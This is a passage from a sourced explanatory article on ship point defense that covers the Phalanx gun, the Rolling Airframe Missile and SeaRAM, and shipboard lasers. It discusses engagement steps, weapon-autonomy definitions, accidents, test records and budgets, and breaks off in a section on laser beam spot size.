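# Ship point defense from guns to missiles and lasers: time, ammunition and the human decision to fire

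## The automatic gun and the steps of an engagement

Point defense protects a ship from threats heading toward that ship, at ranges of up to about ten kilometers. For more than forty years the usual weapon has been a radar-directed rapid-fire gun. According to *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), the most widely deployed of these guns is the American Phalanx, which can find a target, open fire and cease fire without anyone pulling a trigger. Navies are now supplementing such guns, and in some places replacing them, with short-range missiles and lasers. These newer weapons differ from the gun in how much time they leave a crew to decide and how many targets they can engage, and therefore in how much of the decision to fire a person can realistically make.

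### Why ships need a last layer

On 21 October 1967 Egyptian missile boats off Port Said sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-designed Styx missiles. Until then, according to the naval reference site NavWeaps, fleets had planned their air defense around crewed aircraft. Small, fast, low-flying missiles posed a different problem, which was worrying because even a minor navy could afford the boats that carried them. The US Navy pursued both a short-range version of the Sea Sparrow missile, already on trial before the sinking, and an automatic gun. General Dynamics developed the gun from an Army anti-aircraft vehicle. The Navy tried a prototype aboard USS *King* in 1973 and put the first production mounts on the carrier *Coral Sea* in 1980.

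The hardest of these missiles to stop is the sea-skimmer, an anti-ship cruise missile that approaches a few meters above the waves. Radar beams travel in nearly straight lines while the Earth curves away, so a ship's radar cannot detect the missile until it comes over the horizon. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, said in Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) that a low missile may stay out of sight until it is well inside the maximum range of the ship's long-range interceptors, in which case the ship cannot use much of that range.

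A one-way attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries an explosive charge and crashes into its target. These drones are generally slower and cheaper than cruise missiles, so an attacker can send more of them. Ships now face both threats, often on the same deployment. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* reports that between 19 October 2023 and the end of January 2024, US destroyers and aircraft shot down at least 68 drones and 19 anti-ship missiles launched by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that the destroyer USS *Spruance* destroyed twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles on its 2026 deployment to the Middle East.

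A US destroyer first defends itself with missiles. The Standard and Evolved Sea Sparrow types engage at eight miles (about 12 kilometers) or more, according to Lendon, in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. The ship's five-inch gun has a shorter range than these missiles but a longer range than Phalanx. The ship also uses jammers, which confuse the radar in the attacking missile's nose with false signals, and decoys, such as clouds of metallic strips called chaff, which give the missile another target to home on. Phalanx fires at anything that gets past these defenses.

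That happened on 30 January 2024, when a Houthi cruise missile came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* and the ship's Phalanx shot it down. Carl Schuster, a former Navy captain whom Lendon interviewed, estimated that the missile was flying at about 600 miles per hour, that the gun fired for two to three seconds, and that about four seconds remained before impact. These estimates are consistent, since a missile at that speed covers a nautical mile in just under seven seconds, and a gun that opened fire near that distance would have finished about four seconds before impact. Officials have not explained why the outer layers of defense failed to stop the missile, though van Tol suggests it may have approached by skimming the sea.

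Even a successful shot at this distance can endanger the ship. According to Schuster, large fragments of a destroyed missile can fly up to 500 meters, and from about 200 meters they can pierce unarmored parts of a ship. He thought that roughly 2 percent of the debris from a subsonic missile like this one might reach the ship, compared with as much as 70 percent from a faster weapon. These are one analyst's rough figures, but they show why a captain would not choose to rely on the gun alone.

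### From detection to kill assessment

Every engagement follows the same steps, whatever the weapon: detect, track, identify, evaluate, authorize, fire and assess. For a long-range missile shot, the ship's main radars detect and track, its officers identify and authorize, and its combat system (the ship-wide software and consoles, such as Aegis on US destroyers) combines the sensors and directs the weapons. Phalanx carries out nearly all of these steps on one mount weighing about six tonnes. It is a close-in weapon system (CIWS), a short-range mount with its own sensors and fire control, built to destroy threats that have passed the ship's other defenses. It needs little more from the ship than deck space, electricity, cooling water and a heading signal.

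A search radar detects targets, turning 90 times a minute to sweep the whole horizon every two-thirds of a second. It filters out echoes from stationary objects. According to NavWeaps, in trials aboard the destroyer *Bigelow* in 1977, the mount distinguished small missile-like targets from nearby islands under heavy jamming. The radar picks up an incoming missile at about 10 nautical miles (18.5 kilometers).

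The computer then uses successive echoes to build a track, a running estimate of the object's position, course and speed. At about 5 nautical miles, a second antenna, the tracking radar, locks on and follows that one target far more precisely. The current version, Block 1B, adds a stabilized electro-optical sensor. The US Navy's official fact file on the gun, *MK 15* (2021), lists this sensor as a means of countering small boats, helicopters and drones.

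The mount does least at identification, the step of establishing what an object is and whose it is. Military aircraft carry transponders that identify them as friendly by answering a coded radio challenge. According to a 2009 description on NavWeaps, Phalanx does not read those answers, so it could not distinguish a friendly aircraft from a missile if the aircraft flew at the ship the way a missile does. Later mounts can receive data from Aegis, but the crew is the main source of knowledge about who else is in the area.

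The software evaluates objects by a few rules about their motion instead of identifying them. It discards anything moving away from the ship. For each remaining object, it calculates from heading and speed whether the object could still maneuver to hit the ship, and checks that the speed lies between a minimum and a maximum that the operator can adjust. It treats objects that pass as threats and ranks them by priority, up to six at a time.

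The gun's two main modes differ at the authorization step. In manual mode, the computer runs the sequence up to a recommendation to fire, and an operator fires the gun from a panel in the combat information center, the compartment from which the crew fights the ship. In automatic mode, the program goes straight from evaluation to firing. An override lets the operator break off an engagement. The crew chooses the mode in advance, and in automatic mode that choice is the only authorization required to fire.

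Once the gun fires, the tracking radar follows the outgoing shells as well as the target. The computer measures the gap between the two and shifts the barrels to close it, a method called closed-loop spotting. The shells are dense metal penetrators with no explosive. They work by setting off the missile's warhead or by damaging the airframe so badly that the rush of air tears it apart.

In the last step, assessment, the software counts a target as destroyed when it vanishes from the radar, or when its speed and direction change abruptly as the airframe breaks up. The gun then moves to the next threat or ceases fire. Stopping promptly matters because ammunition is limited. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* describes an upgrade that matched the length of each burst to the type of target, so that one load of shells would last for more engagements.

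*Phalanx Close-In Weapon System* (2024), by the gun's maker, General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems, gives the same rates of fire and magazine size as the Navy. At the higher rate, the magazine lasts about 21 seconds, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*.

| Phalanx, public figures | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of fire against missiles and aircraft | 4,500 rounds per minute | US Navy |
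| Rate of fire against boats and other small threats | 3,000 rounds per minute | US Navy |
| Ammunition on the mount | 1,550 rounds of 20 mm | US Navy |
| Continuous fire at the higher rate | about 21 seconds | Defense Industry Daily |
| Muzzle velocity | 1,113 meters per second | NavWeaps |
| Range at which the gun opens fire | about 3,600 meters | NavWeaps |
| Maximum effective range, older ammunition | 1,490 meters | NavWeaps |

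The Navy's current fact file gives no range, and an older Navy fact sheet, GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, lists it as "Classified", so every public figure is unofficial. The two ranges are also hard to reconcile. If a shell lost no speed in flight, one fired when a 600-mile-per-hour missile was 3,600 meters away would meet it at about 2,900 meters, nearly twice the published effective range. The first seconds of fire may have a low chance of hitting. The newer cartridge, whose longer effective range NavWeaps does not quantify, may also close part of the gap. A reasonable working figure for the distance at which the gun can be expected to kill is one and a half to two kilometers, which is consistent with the *Gravely* engagement.

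### Degrees of human involvement

US policy classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing targets. The governing directive is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the White House told the Pentagon to review in 2026. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a type of autonomous system designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches semi-autonomous weapons to the more familiar phrase human "in the loop," supervised ones to "on the loop" and fully autonomous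 ones to "out of the loop."

Phalanx is semi-autonomous in manual mode, where an operator accepts or ignores each recommendation, and operator-supervised in automatic mode. Under the directive, switching the gun to automatic does not count as selecting its targets, because a specific target group must be a discrete set, such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft, and "all incoming missiles" is a general class. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* concludes more broadly that a weapon's category depends on what its users permit it to do as well as on what it can do.

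The definitions also leave open whether a supervising operator has time to intervene. At 4,500 rounds a minute, a burst of two to three seconds fires 150 to 225 shells. An operator who sees the gun turn toward the wrong object may be able to cut the burst short or prevent the next one, but cannot stop shells already fired. When the whole engagement is quicker than a person can notice, understand and react, an operator who is formally on the loop is in practice out of it. The Navy accepted this when it adopted the gun, which, as Kunstmann explains, exists to respond faster than people can.

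These categories all depend on one step, the selection of the target. The other steps can be automatic in a weapon of any category. Under the US Department of Defense's definition, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the munition on its final approach, so long as an operator keeps control over which targets to engage. Phalanx in manual mode is a weapon of this kind. It automates detection, tracking, evaluation, aiming and assessment as it does in automatic mode, and the only difference is who authorizes fire. Calling one weapon "more automated" than another is therefore uninformative unless the writer names the step. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government similarly wrote that the appropriate level of human judgment can differ "even across different functions in a weapon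 system."

Three accidents in the gun's history, all recounted by NavWeaps, show how much depends on the step:

- In 1987 two Iraqi Exocet missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. The Phalanx was in standby and never engaged. All its automation was worth nothing because no one had switched it on.
- In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack, the Phalanx on the frigate USS *Jarrett* was in an automatic mode and malfunctioned. It targeted chaff that the battleship USS *Missouri* had fired as a decoy, and four rounds struck the *Missouri*. The fault lay in the choice of target, and no human decision stood between it and the burst. A British ship shot down the missile.
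- In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down an American A-6 aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected safely. The radar had locked onto the aircraft instead of the target behind it, but the gun was in manual control, and the gunnery officer gave the order to fire too early.

Of these cases, *Yugiri* is the strongest evidence that requiring a person to pull the trigger is not a sufficient safeguard. A person authorized the shot, but that did not stop the error made at the tracking step. When a navy replaces the gun with a missile that steers itself to the target, it automates more of the firing step than it did with a shell, but the authority to launch may remain unchanged.

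## The Rolling Airframe Missile and SeaRAM

The Rolling Airframe Missile (RAM) is a supersonic missile, about 2.8 meters long, that does the same job as the Phalanx gun. The United States and Germany developed it together to destroy anti-ship missiles a few kilometers from the ship. Phalanx has to keep correcting its aim while it fires, but a RAM corrects its own course after launch, so the crew can turn to the next target at once.

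### Why the missile rolls

Many anti-ship missiles find their ship with a radar in the nose, and RAM's designers built it to detect that radar and home on it. In *RAM Guided Missile Weapon System* (1981), Bruns and Jarrell reported that nine countries had produced at least 27 kinds of cruise missile, a large share of which guided themselves by radar.

RAM measures the direction of the signal with an interferometer, in this case a pair of small antennas facing forward. When the source is dead ahead, the radio wave reaches both antennas at once. When the source is off to one side, the wave reaches one antenna slightly earlier, and the receiver registers the lag as a difference in phase between the two signals. For antennas a distance *d* apart, a wavelength *λ* and a source at an angle *θ* from the missile's axis, in the plane of the antennas:

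phase difference = 360° × (*d* / *λ*) × sin *θ*

A fixed pair of antennas mounted side by side would measure the target's angle left and right but not up and down. The readings would also be ambiguous, because phase repeats every 360 degrees. Antennas 10 centimeters apart, for example, would fit in a missile body less than 13 centimeters wide. If a radar transmits at 10 gigahertz, a wavelength of 3 centimeters, the phase difference between the two antennas passes 180 degrees before the target is 9 degrees off the axis. Beyond that point, several directions give the same reading.

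Rolling the whole missile solves both problems. Elko, Howard and colleagues (2001), in *Rolling Airframe Missile*, explain that the roll turns the antennas through every plane, so the phase difference rises and falls as a sine wave once per revolution. The height of the wave depends on how far off the axis the target lies, and its timing depends on the target's direction. The electronics use this changing signal instead of a single reading, which, according to Bruns and Jarrell, removes the ambiguity. The roll also lets the original missile steer with only one pair of movable fins, because they face every direction during each revolution.

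A rifled guide in the launch tube starts the missile rolling, and slightly slanted tail fins keep it rolling. A gyroscope measures the missile's pitching and yawing so the electronics can subtract them from the signal. Two more antennas face backward. The receiver rejects any radar signal that is stronger there than at the front, because it must come from behind, usually from the missile's own ship.

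Radio homing brings the missile close to the target. An infrared seeker, which steers more accurately, then guides it toward the target's heated skin and engine exhaust. An optical fuze sets off the warhead as the missile passes the target, and a contact fuze does so on a direct hit. Bruns and Jarrell give the lethal distance of air-defense warheads as typically 5 to 50 feet (1.5 to 15 meters), so a RAM can kill with a near miss, whereas a solid Phalanx shell has to hit. The designers took the infrared seeker from the shoulder-fired Stinger and the rocket motor, warhead and fuze from the Sidewinder air-to-air missile.

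### From Block 0 to Block 2B

The original version, Block 0, reached the US fleet in the early 1990s. It homed on the target's radar signal for most of its flight. A heat-seeking missile, or one that switched on its radar only near the end of its flight, gave Block 0 little or no signal to follow. In January 1994 the Navy therefore wrote a requirement for a version that could engage incoming missiles that emitted no radio signal.

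That version, Block 1, entered service in 1999. It kept the radio receiver and added a mode in which the missile homes on heat from the start. In this mode, the missile has no radio signal to lead it toward the target and must search for a warm spot as it flies, so the launcher has to point accurately in both bearing and elevation. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, the program's technical adviser, put a camera in an empty missile canister to measure the pointing error of the whole system, from radar to launcher, according to Elko and colleagues. The ship also sends the missile the target's expected position and speed, along with a search pattern suited to the uncertainty in both.

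The seeker's infrared view is cluttered and may include sun glint on the water, clouds, other ships, decoys and other RAMs. The laboratory filmed glint off Atlantic City and Virginia Beach and built a computer model of the sea surface to give the seeker's software realistic backgrounds in simulation.

On ships with the Ship Self-Defense System, the combat system chooses between the two homing modes before launch. To establish that a radio signal and a radar track belong to the same object, it first compares their bearings. It then checks whether the object's movements fit its stored data for the type of missile the signal suggests, such as speed, cruising altitude and the distance at which the missile's radar switches on. If everything fits and the signal is strong enough, the system can select radio homing followed by heat homing. Otherwise the Rolling Airframe Missile has to rely on heat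 alone.

This check does more to identify a target than anything in the Phalanx software, which evaluates motion alone. But it only matches an emission with a known missile type to choose a guidance mode, and does not establish that an object is friendly. Signal strength is also an inconsistent guide because layers of air over the sea can trap radio waves and greatly change how much power reaches the ship from the same radar at the same distance.

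In June 1997, a further requirement extended Block 1 to helicopters, aircraft and small boats through new software. These targets often cross in front of the ship instead of heading straight at it. The missile then needs a horizontal search pattern, and the launcher has to aim ahead of the target. The right aim point depends on whether the target keeps crossing or turns toward the ship, so Elko and colleagues proposed widening the search to cover both possibilities. In their simulations, the combat system's estimate of how close an object would pass became less accurate when the object maneuvered.

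The US Navy's *RIM-116 Rolling Airframe Missile (RAM)* (2021) describes Block 2, in service since May 2015, as a response to missiles that maneuver and to radars designed to escape detection. Block 2 has a larger rocket motor, a better radio receiver and four steering fins instead of two. The extra fins made the missile more agile but lost some of the simplicity that rolling had made possible. The missile grew from 74 to 88 kilograms, and its body from 12.7 to nearly 16 centimeters in diameter.

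Block 2B adds a new infrared seeker and a data link between missiles. The War Zone's *Rolling Airframe Missiles To Arm Arleigh Burke Destroyer Fleet* reports that the link lets missiles in a salvo intercept threats collaboratively. The US Navy's *Ship Self Def (Engage: Hard Kill)* (2019), a budget exhibit, lists the change under "raid", the Navy's word for an attack by several missiles. Neither source explains how the missiles use the link. It probably addresses the risk that two heat-seeking missiles flying toward a cluster of targets may settle on the same one and leave another untouched. If so, Block 2B automates part of target selection after launch. Crews firing earlier versions could influence that step only through where and when they aimed each missile.

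### Several missiles in flight at once

Most naval air-defense missiles of the period needed help from the ship all the way to the target. Bruns and Jarrell describe the usual method, semi-active homing, in which a radar on the ship keeps a narrow beam on the target and the missile follows the reflection. In other methods, the ship tracks both the missile and the target and radios steering commands, or the missile rides along the radar beam. All of these methods occupy a tracking radar until the intercept, so a ship with two such radars could fight only two targets at a time, however many missiles it carried.

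The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) gives flight times of 6 to 25 seconds for the Sea Sparrow of the time at its best intercept distances. The ship had to illuminate the target throughout the flight. RAM needs no illumination. Its launcher could fire every three seconds, and a missile took about ten seconds to reach a target 5 kilometers away, so four could be in the air before the first arrived. The number of targets a ship can engage at once therefore depends on the firing rate, the number of missiles on the launcher and the quality of the targeting data, rather than on the number of tracking radars.

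Independence from the ship also has drawbacks. The missile has to correct any error the ship made at launch without further help. The National Research Council listed a radio link from ship to missile as a possible future upgrade that would help RAM find its target in bad weather. This implies that the missiles of 2001 had no such link and that weather could hamper them. Without a link, the crew had no control over a RAM of that generation after launch, whereas a Phalanx operator who sees a mistake can cut the burst short.

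### The Mk 49 launcher and SeaRAM

Ships fire RAM from two types of launcher, the Mk 49 and SeaRAM. The Mk 49 holds 21 missiles and has no search or tracking radar, so it gets its targets from the ship's combat system, which can use the ship's existing sensors. On the dock landing ships that Elko and colleagues describe, these included a search radar, a receiver for enemy radar signals and the radar on the ship's Phalanx gun.

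RAM and Phalanx were closely related from the start. Bruns and Jarrell show that the 1981 plan based a RAM launcher on a modified Phalanx mount, with 24 missiles replacing the gun and both radars. A second planned arrangement replaced two of the eight larger missiles in an existing Sea Sparrow launcher with ten RAMs.

SeaRAM again uses the Phalanx mount, but keeps the radars. According to the National Research Council, industry developed it in response to a request from the British navy. The US Navy's *SeaRAM Close-In Weapon System (CIWS) Anti-Ship Missile Defense System* (2021) describes it as combining an 11-missile launcher with the search and tracking radar and electro-optical sensor of Phalanx Block 1B, along with that gun's ability to evaluate threats and assign a weapon to them. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, adds in its fiscal 2016 report that SeaRAM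 has an electronic warfare sensor suite and that its command-and-decision software is a modified version of the software in Phalanx. The launcher replaces the Phalanx gun, not the radar, as the Department of War's *FY 2027 Program Acquisition Costs by Weapon System* wrongly states.

The table compares the three weapons at each step of an engagement.

| Step | Phalanx | SeaRAM | RAM in a Mk 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
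| Detect | Search radar on the mount | Same radar, plus an electronic warfare suite | The ship's radars and receivers |
| Track | Tracking radar and electro-optical sensor on the mount | Same sensors | Combat system, from the ship's sensors |
| Identify and evaluate | Phalanx software, mainly by motion | Modified Phalanx software | Combat system and its operators |
| Authorize | Operator, or the crew's earlier choice of automatic mode | Control arrangements derived from Phalanx | Through the combat system |
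| Fire | Burst of shells; the mount corrects the aim | Missile homes by itself | Missile homes by itself |
| Assess | Radar on the mount | Sensors on the mount | The ship's sensors |

SeaRAM differs most from Phalanx at the firing step, where a missile that steers itself replaces closed-loop spotting, so the ship no longer has to track its own shots. The other steps come largely from Phalanx. The US Navy describes SeaRAM as a system that automatically detects, evaluates, tracks, engages and performs kill assessment, a description that fits Phalanx equally well. Replacing Phalanx with SeaRAM therefore gives a ship a longer-ranged weapon that guides itself after launch, but adds little automation before launch.

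Replacing Phalanx with a Mk 49 changes the ship more, because detection, tracking and evaluation move from a self-contained mount to the combat system. That system draws on more sensors and is used by the people with the fullest picture of nearby aircraft. But a failure or misalignment elsewhere in the ship can then spoil the shot. SeaRAM can keep searching and firing with its own sensors if the ship's main radars are busy or damaged, but those sensors were designed for a gun with a much shorter range.

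SeaRAM's sensors also make it heavier. It weighs about 8 tonnes above deck with 11 missiles, whereas a Mk 49 with 21 Block 2 missiles weighs about 5.4 tonnes above deck and 0.9 below. SeaRAM is still easier to fit. Lundquist (2016) reports that it occupies the same deck space as a Phalanx and uses the same power. Naval News' *Raytheon to provide SeaRAM for Australia's Upgraded Mogami-class frigates* calls it a "bolt on" solution and notes that the Mk 49 penetrates the deck and needs costlier integration with the ship.

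The main advantage of both launchers is their range. The Navy treats RAM's range as classified. The National Research Council gave the best intercept distances for the 2001 version as 0.8 to 5 kilometers, and Naval News gives current missiles a range of about 9 kilometers, compared with 1.5 to 2 kilometers for Phalanx. An intercept several kilometers away leaves the wreckage much farther from the ship than in the *Gravely* engagement and may leave time for another shot.

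### The test record

Elko and colleagues report more than 150 RAM flight tests by 2001, with a success rate above 95 percent. That rate deserves some caution because the laboratory that published it had helped develop the missile, and the article does not define success. The rate also covers the missile's whole development, from single engineering shots to trials with a complete combat system.

The most demanding of those trials took place in 1998 and 1999 aboard the Self-Defense Test Ship, a former warship the Navy uses for firings too dangerous for a crewed vessel. The targets included Exocet and Harpoon missiles and several versions of the Vandal, a supersonic target. Block 1 successfully engaged both targets that emitted radar signals and targets that did not, which was the purpose of the upgrade. Before each firing, the laboratory calculated when the ship would detect the target, when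 it would have a firm track and what data it would pass to the missile. This is sound engineering practice, but it gave the testers a great deal of advance knowledge about each attack that a crew on patrol would not have.

By the 2010s, much of the Navy's work on RAM concerned the connection between the missile and the ship. RAM gets no help from the ship after launch, so it depends heavily on what the ship gives it beforehand. The Fire Control Loop Improvement Process aimed to coordinate detection, control and engagement more precisely. The US Navy's *Ship Self Def (Engage: Hard Kill)* (2017) shows that the changes extended to the Block 2 missile's software, the launcher's software and the interface with the combat system. The same effort led to an upgraded missile, Block 2A.

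NAVSEA's *Navy SSDS and RAM Block 2* (2016), a release from the command that buys the Navy's ships and their weapons, reports that the improved combination of the Ship Self-Defense System, a Mk 49 launcher and Block 2 missiles destroyed two supersonic sea-skimming targets in a live firing at Point Mugu, California, in April 2016. This is stronger evidence than a hit on a single target flying straight, because the combat system had to handle two maneuvering targets at once.

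NAVSEA also counted the firing as the eighth successful live-fire test of Block 2 since 2013, but did not give the number of failures. Even if there were none, eight tests are a small sample, because a missile that worked only 69 percent of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all eight.

How well SeaRAM would defend a destroyer remains uncertain. The Navy fired it from the Self-Defense Test Ship between December 2015 and March 2016, and from the destroyer USS *Porter* off Spain on 4 March 2016. An officer whom Lundquist quotes called the *Porter* event a "flawless live-fire intercept of a drone target." But DOT&E considered the same series of tests and concluded only that SeaRAM had shown "some capability" against anti-ship cruise missiles. There were too few data, and the targets resembled advanced missiles too poorly, for a meaningful quantitative assessment.

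Both accounts can be accurate. The intercept showed that the new mount could detect a target, launch a missile and hit, but not how often SeaRAM would succeed against a faster or more evasive missile, against several at once, or while the destroyer was firing its other weapons. DOT&E asked for tests of that last situation and for computer simulation of the destroyer's whole combat system. The Navy had also failed to develop a multi-stage supersonic target, so there was no way to assess SeaRAM against missiles of that type.

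The office also found that SeaRAM's older electronic warfare suite prevented it from using the Block 2 missile to its full capability. The details are classified, but the finding matters because Block 2 was designed partly to home on radar emissions that earlier versions could not use.

The tests were incomplete partly because of how the Navy had acquired SeaRAM. It was not a formal acquisition program, so testers had no approved requirements to measure it against. The Navy's independent operational testers did not run the trials, and DOT&E had not approved the plans. DOT&E reported to Congress in December 2016 because the Navy had deployed SeaRAM on destroyers without any operational testing.

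Later test information comes mostly from budget papers. In 2019 the Navy planned the first guided flights of Block 2B for fiscal 2020 and 2021. HigherGov's *Ship Self Defense (Engage: Hard Kill)*, a summary of the fiscal 2024 request, includes work to correct problems found in those development flights but doesn't describe the problems. Neither document answers the test office's question about SeaRAM on destroyers.

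### From Littoral Combat Ships to the destroyer fleet

According to the National Research Council, RAM began replacing the Phalanx gun on some American capital ships in the mid-1990s. SeaRAM brought the missile to ships with simpler combat systems. The Navy first deployed it in 2009 on USS *Independence*, a Littoral Combat Ship built for speed in coastal waters. The other of the two Littoral Combat Ship designs, the small, fast *Freedom* class, carries RAM in a Mk 49 launcher.

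The Navy next put SeaRAM on destroyers because of an urgent request. It had based four of them at Rota, in Spain, to defend Europe against ballistic missiles. Their older version of Aegis could watch for ballistic missiles or defend the ship against aircraft and cruise missiles, but not both at once. Rear Admiral Jon Hill, whose office was responsible for the ships' combat systems, said in 2015 that "they're putting all their radar energy up in space," USNI News reported. The Navy considered stationing a second ship nearby as a guard but chose SeaRAM instead. SeaRAM has its own radar, so it could search for low-flying missiles while the ship's main radar searched for ballistic missiles.

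No spare systems existed, so Hill took equipment intended for a foreign customer. USS *Porter* received the first system, and the Navy planned to equip *Carney*, *Ross* and *Donald Cook* next. SeaRAM replaced one of the two Phalanx guns on each ship. The main difficulty was that SeaRAM overlooked the vertical cells from which the destroyer launches its larger missiles, and Hill worried that it might fire while one of those missiles was rising past it. Although SeaRAM is a self-contained weapon, the Navy had to write software to coordinate it with the ship's Aegis combat system.

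In its fiscal 2025 budget request, the Navy proposed a much larger change: replacing Phalanx with RAM launchers across the *Arleigh Burke* class, the standard American destroyer. Ships with the latest Aegis combat system would get the Mk 49 launcher, and those whose combat systems could not work with it would get SeaRAM. The request covered 72 ships, and the Navy had 73 of the class at the time. The War Zone noted that the request gave no completion date and left unclear what would happen on ships with two Phalanx guns.

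The same article gives arguments for and against the exchange. RAM engages targets sooner and farther away than the gun, and it works better against those that are fast or maneuver sharply. Its heat seeker also helps against stealthy missiles that radar has trouble tracking. But a large drone attack could quickly use up SeaRAM's 11 missiles, and sailors have to reload either launcher by hand on an exposed deck, as they do with Phalanx.

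The plan continued in the next budget. HigherGov's *Ship Missile Support Equipment*, a summary of the fiscal 2026 request, describes new RAM launchers for *Arleigh Burke* destroyers, to be installed during scheduled maintenance, and modifications that allow launchers to fire Block 2B. The Navy asked for $455.8 million under this heading, up from $376.8 million the year before. But the heading covers many other systems, so it is unclear from the increase how much more the Navy intended to spend on RAM launchers.

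For fiscal 2027 the public evidence is less direct. The Department of War requested 116 new RAMs, down from 148 in 2025 and 123 in 2026, and 124 upgrade kits for older versions. Its overview does not mention launchers for destroyers, but the Navy pays for launchers from a different account, so the omission does not suggest cancellation. A passage Janes quotes from the Navy's May 2026 shipbuilding plan lists "terminal defence" among the capabilities the Navy is adding to the destroyer class but names no weapon. The War Zone's *Coyote, Roadrunner Loitering Drone Interceptors To Arm U.S. Navy Destroyers* describes the Navy as moving to replace Phalanx on all its destroyers.

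The missile purchases suggest a slow conversion. Fitting one launcher on each of 72 destroyers would require 792 missiles for a first load if every ship received SeaRAM, and 1,512 if every ship received a Mk 49. The three budgets together buy 387 new missiles, though the Navy can also draw on existing stocks. RAM has not shared in the surge in purchases of other interceptors. The same fiscal 2027 request raises purchases of the Standard Missile-6, a long-range ship-launched interceptor, from 166 to 540 but slightly reduces those of RAM, even though *Surface Navy 2026* (Fabey, 2026) reports that RAM's program director at Raytheon, the manufacturer, spoke of rising demand.

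Another HigherGov budget summary describes a project to fit Block 2B to a new version of SeaRAM for *Nimitz*-class aircraft carriers, to defend against advanced raids.

Australia faces the same choice between launchers. In 2026 Mitsubishi Heavy Industries ordered SeaRAM from Raytheon for the first three of Australia's 11 Upgraded *Mogami*-class frigates, with deliveries to begin in late 2028. Naval News notes that SeaRAM is already standard on the Japanese design, so the order follows from Australia's choice of ship. Naval News believes Australia prefers the Mk 49 for its larger *Hunter*-class frigates. The Mk 49 costs more to integrate but holds nearly twice as many missiles.

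## How a laser disables a drone or missile

A laser weapon heats its target with a narrow beam of light, usually at an invisible infrared wavelength, whereas the Phalanx gun and the Rolling Airframe Missile both send an object to meet it. Light covers 3 kilometers in ten millionths of a second. A missile flying at 240 meters per second moves about 2 millimeters in that time, so the laser doesn't have to aim ahead. But the beam usually has to stay on one spot for several seconds before the target fails. This dwell time depends on the laser's power, the range, the air in between and the part of the target that the beam hits.

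### From radar cue to visible damage

The ship's radar detects and tracks the object and passes its position to the laser mount, which turns toward it. A radar track is too coarse to hold a beam on one part of a drone, so the mount then finds the object with a camera that looks through a telescope. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Shipboard Lasers* (2026) describes this handover in an October 2021 test at Wallops Island, Virginia, where the HELIOS laser received the track of a fast target from the Aegis combat system, found it optically and fired. Physics Today's *The new laser weapons* allows a few seconds for turning and tracking before the beam starts to do damage.

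Software then follows the object from one video frame to the next, and a small, fast-moving mirror steers the beam to compensate for the ship's vibration and the target's movement. Keeping the beam within 1 centimeter of a chosen point 3 kilometers away requires aiming it to within about 3 microradians (millionths of a radian), or about 0.0002 degrees.

The telescope also helps identify targets, the step Phalanx performs least well. According to Seapower's *High-Powered Lasers Boost Anti-Ship Cruise Missile Capability*, Navy laser scientist Christopher Lloyd said sailors who tested a laser aboard USS *Ponce* found it a better sensor than their other systems. A magnified picture can show what kind of drone is approaching and perhaps what it is carrying, but it may not show who owns the drone. In fog, there may be no picture.

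An operator or software then chooses the aimpoint, the spot the beam will heat. An operator can pick it on a video screen and let the tracker hold the beam there. The aimpoint might be a camera, an engine or a control surface, and it largely determines how long the beam must stay on the target.

Laser damage can be easy to see. In February 2022, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, a Navy-sponsored prototype fired at a drone that stood in for a subsonic cruise missile. An orange glow appeared on the drone, smoke poured from its engine, and it tumbled down under a parachute. In other cases the crew may have to infer the damage from a change in the target's flight. If they stop firing too early, they leave a working weapon in the air, and if they stop too late, they lose time they may need for the next target. Fiedler, Garcia and colleagues (2015) therefore proposed building damage assessment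 into the laser's combat system, so that it could estimate how long the beam must stay on the target and judge the result in near real time.

### Dazzling a sensor or burning through the structure

A dazzler uses a lower-power beam to blind or confuse an optical sensor. The sensor's own lens concentrates the light on its detector, so a beam far too weak to melt metal can wash out the image. An undamaged detector recovers when the beam stops, but a stronger beam can burn it out. The Congressional Research Service lists this range of effects as an advantage of lasers, because a crew can start with a warning or reversible jamming and move up to disabling damage.

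Dazzling works only if the target needs the sensor. It can spoil a surveillance drone's view of the ship or confuse a missile that homes on an optical image. It does nothing to a missile guided by radar, and a drone flying to stored coordinates may not need a camera. A dazzled drone also stays in the air, so the crew has difficulty telling whether the beam worked.

Burning through a target's structure works on more kinds of targets than destroying its guidance sensor, but takes much more energy. Mark Gunzinger, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, argues in its *Army Boosting Laser Weapons Power Tenfold* that destroying the sensor a weapon uses for final guidance is sometimes enough. However, a missile already close to the ship and flying straight at it may still hit without that sensor.

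### Spot size, air and dwell time

Even a perfect beam spreads as it travels. If it has a smooth profile, brightest in the middle, the smallest spot it can form has a diameter of about:

*d*₀ = 4*λR* / (π*D*)

Here *λ* is the wavelength, *R* is the range and *D* is the diameter of the beam as it leaves the ship. *Effects of Relative Platform and Target Motion on Propagation* (Emir, 2016) models a shipboard laser with a wavelength of 1.064 micrometers and a beam 30 centimeters wide. For that laser, the formula gives a spot of 1.4 centimeters at 3 kilometers.

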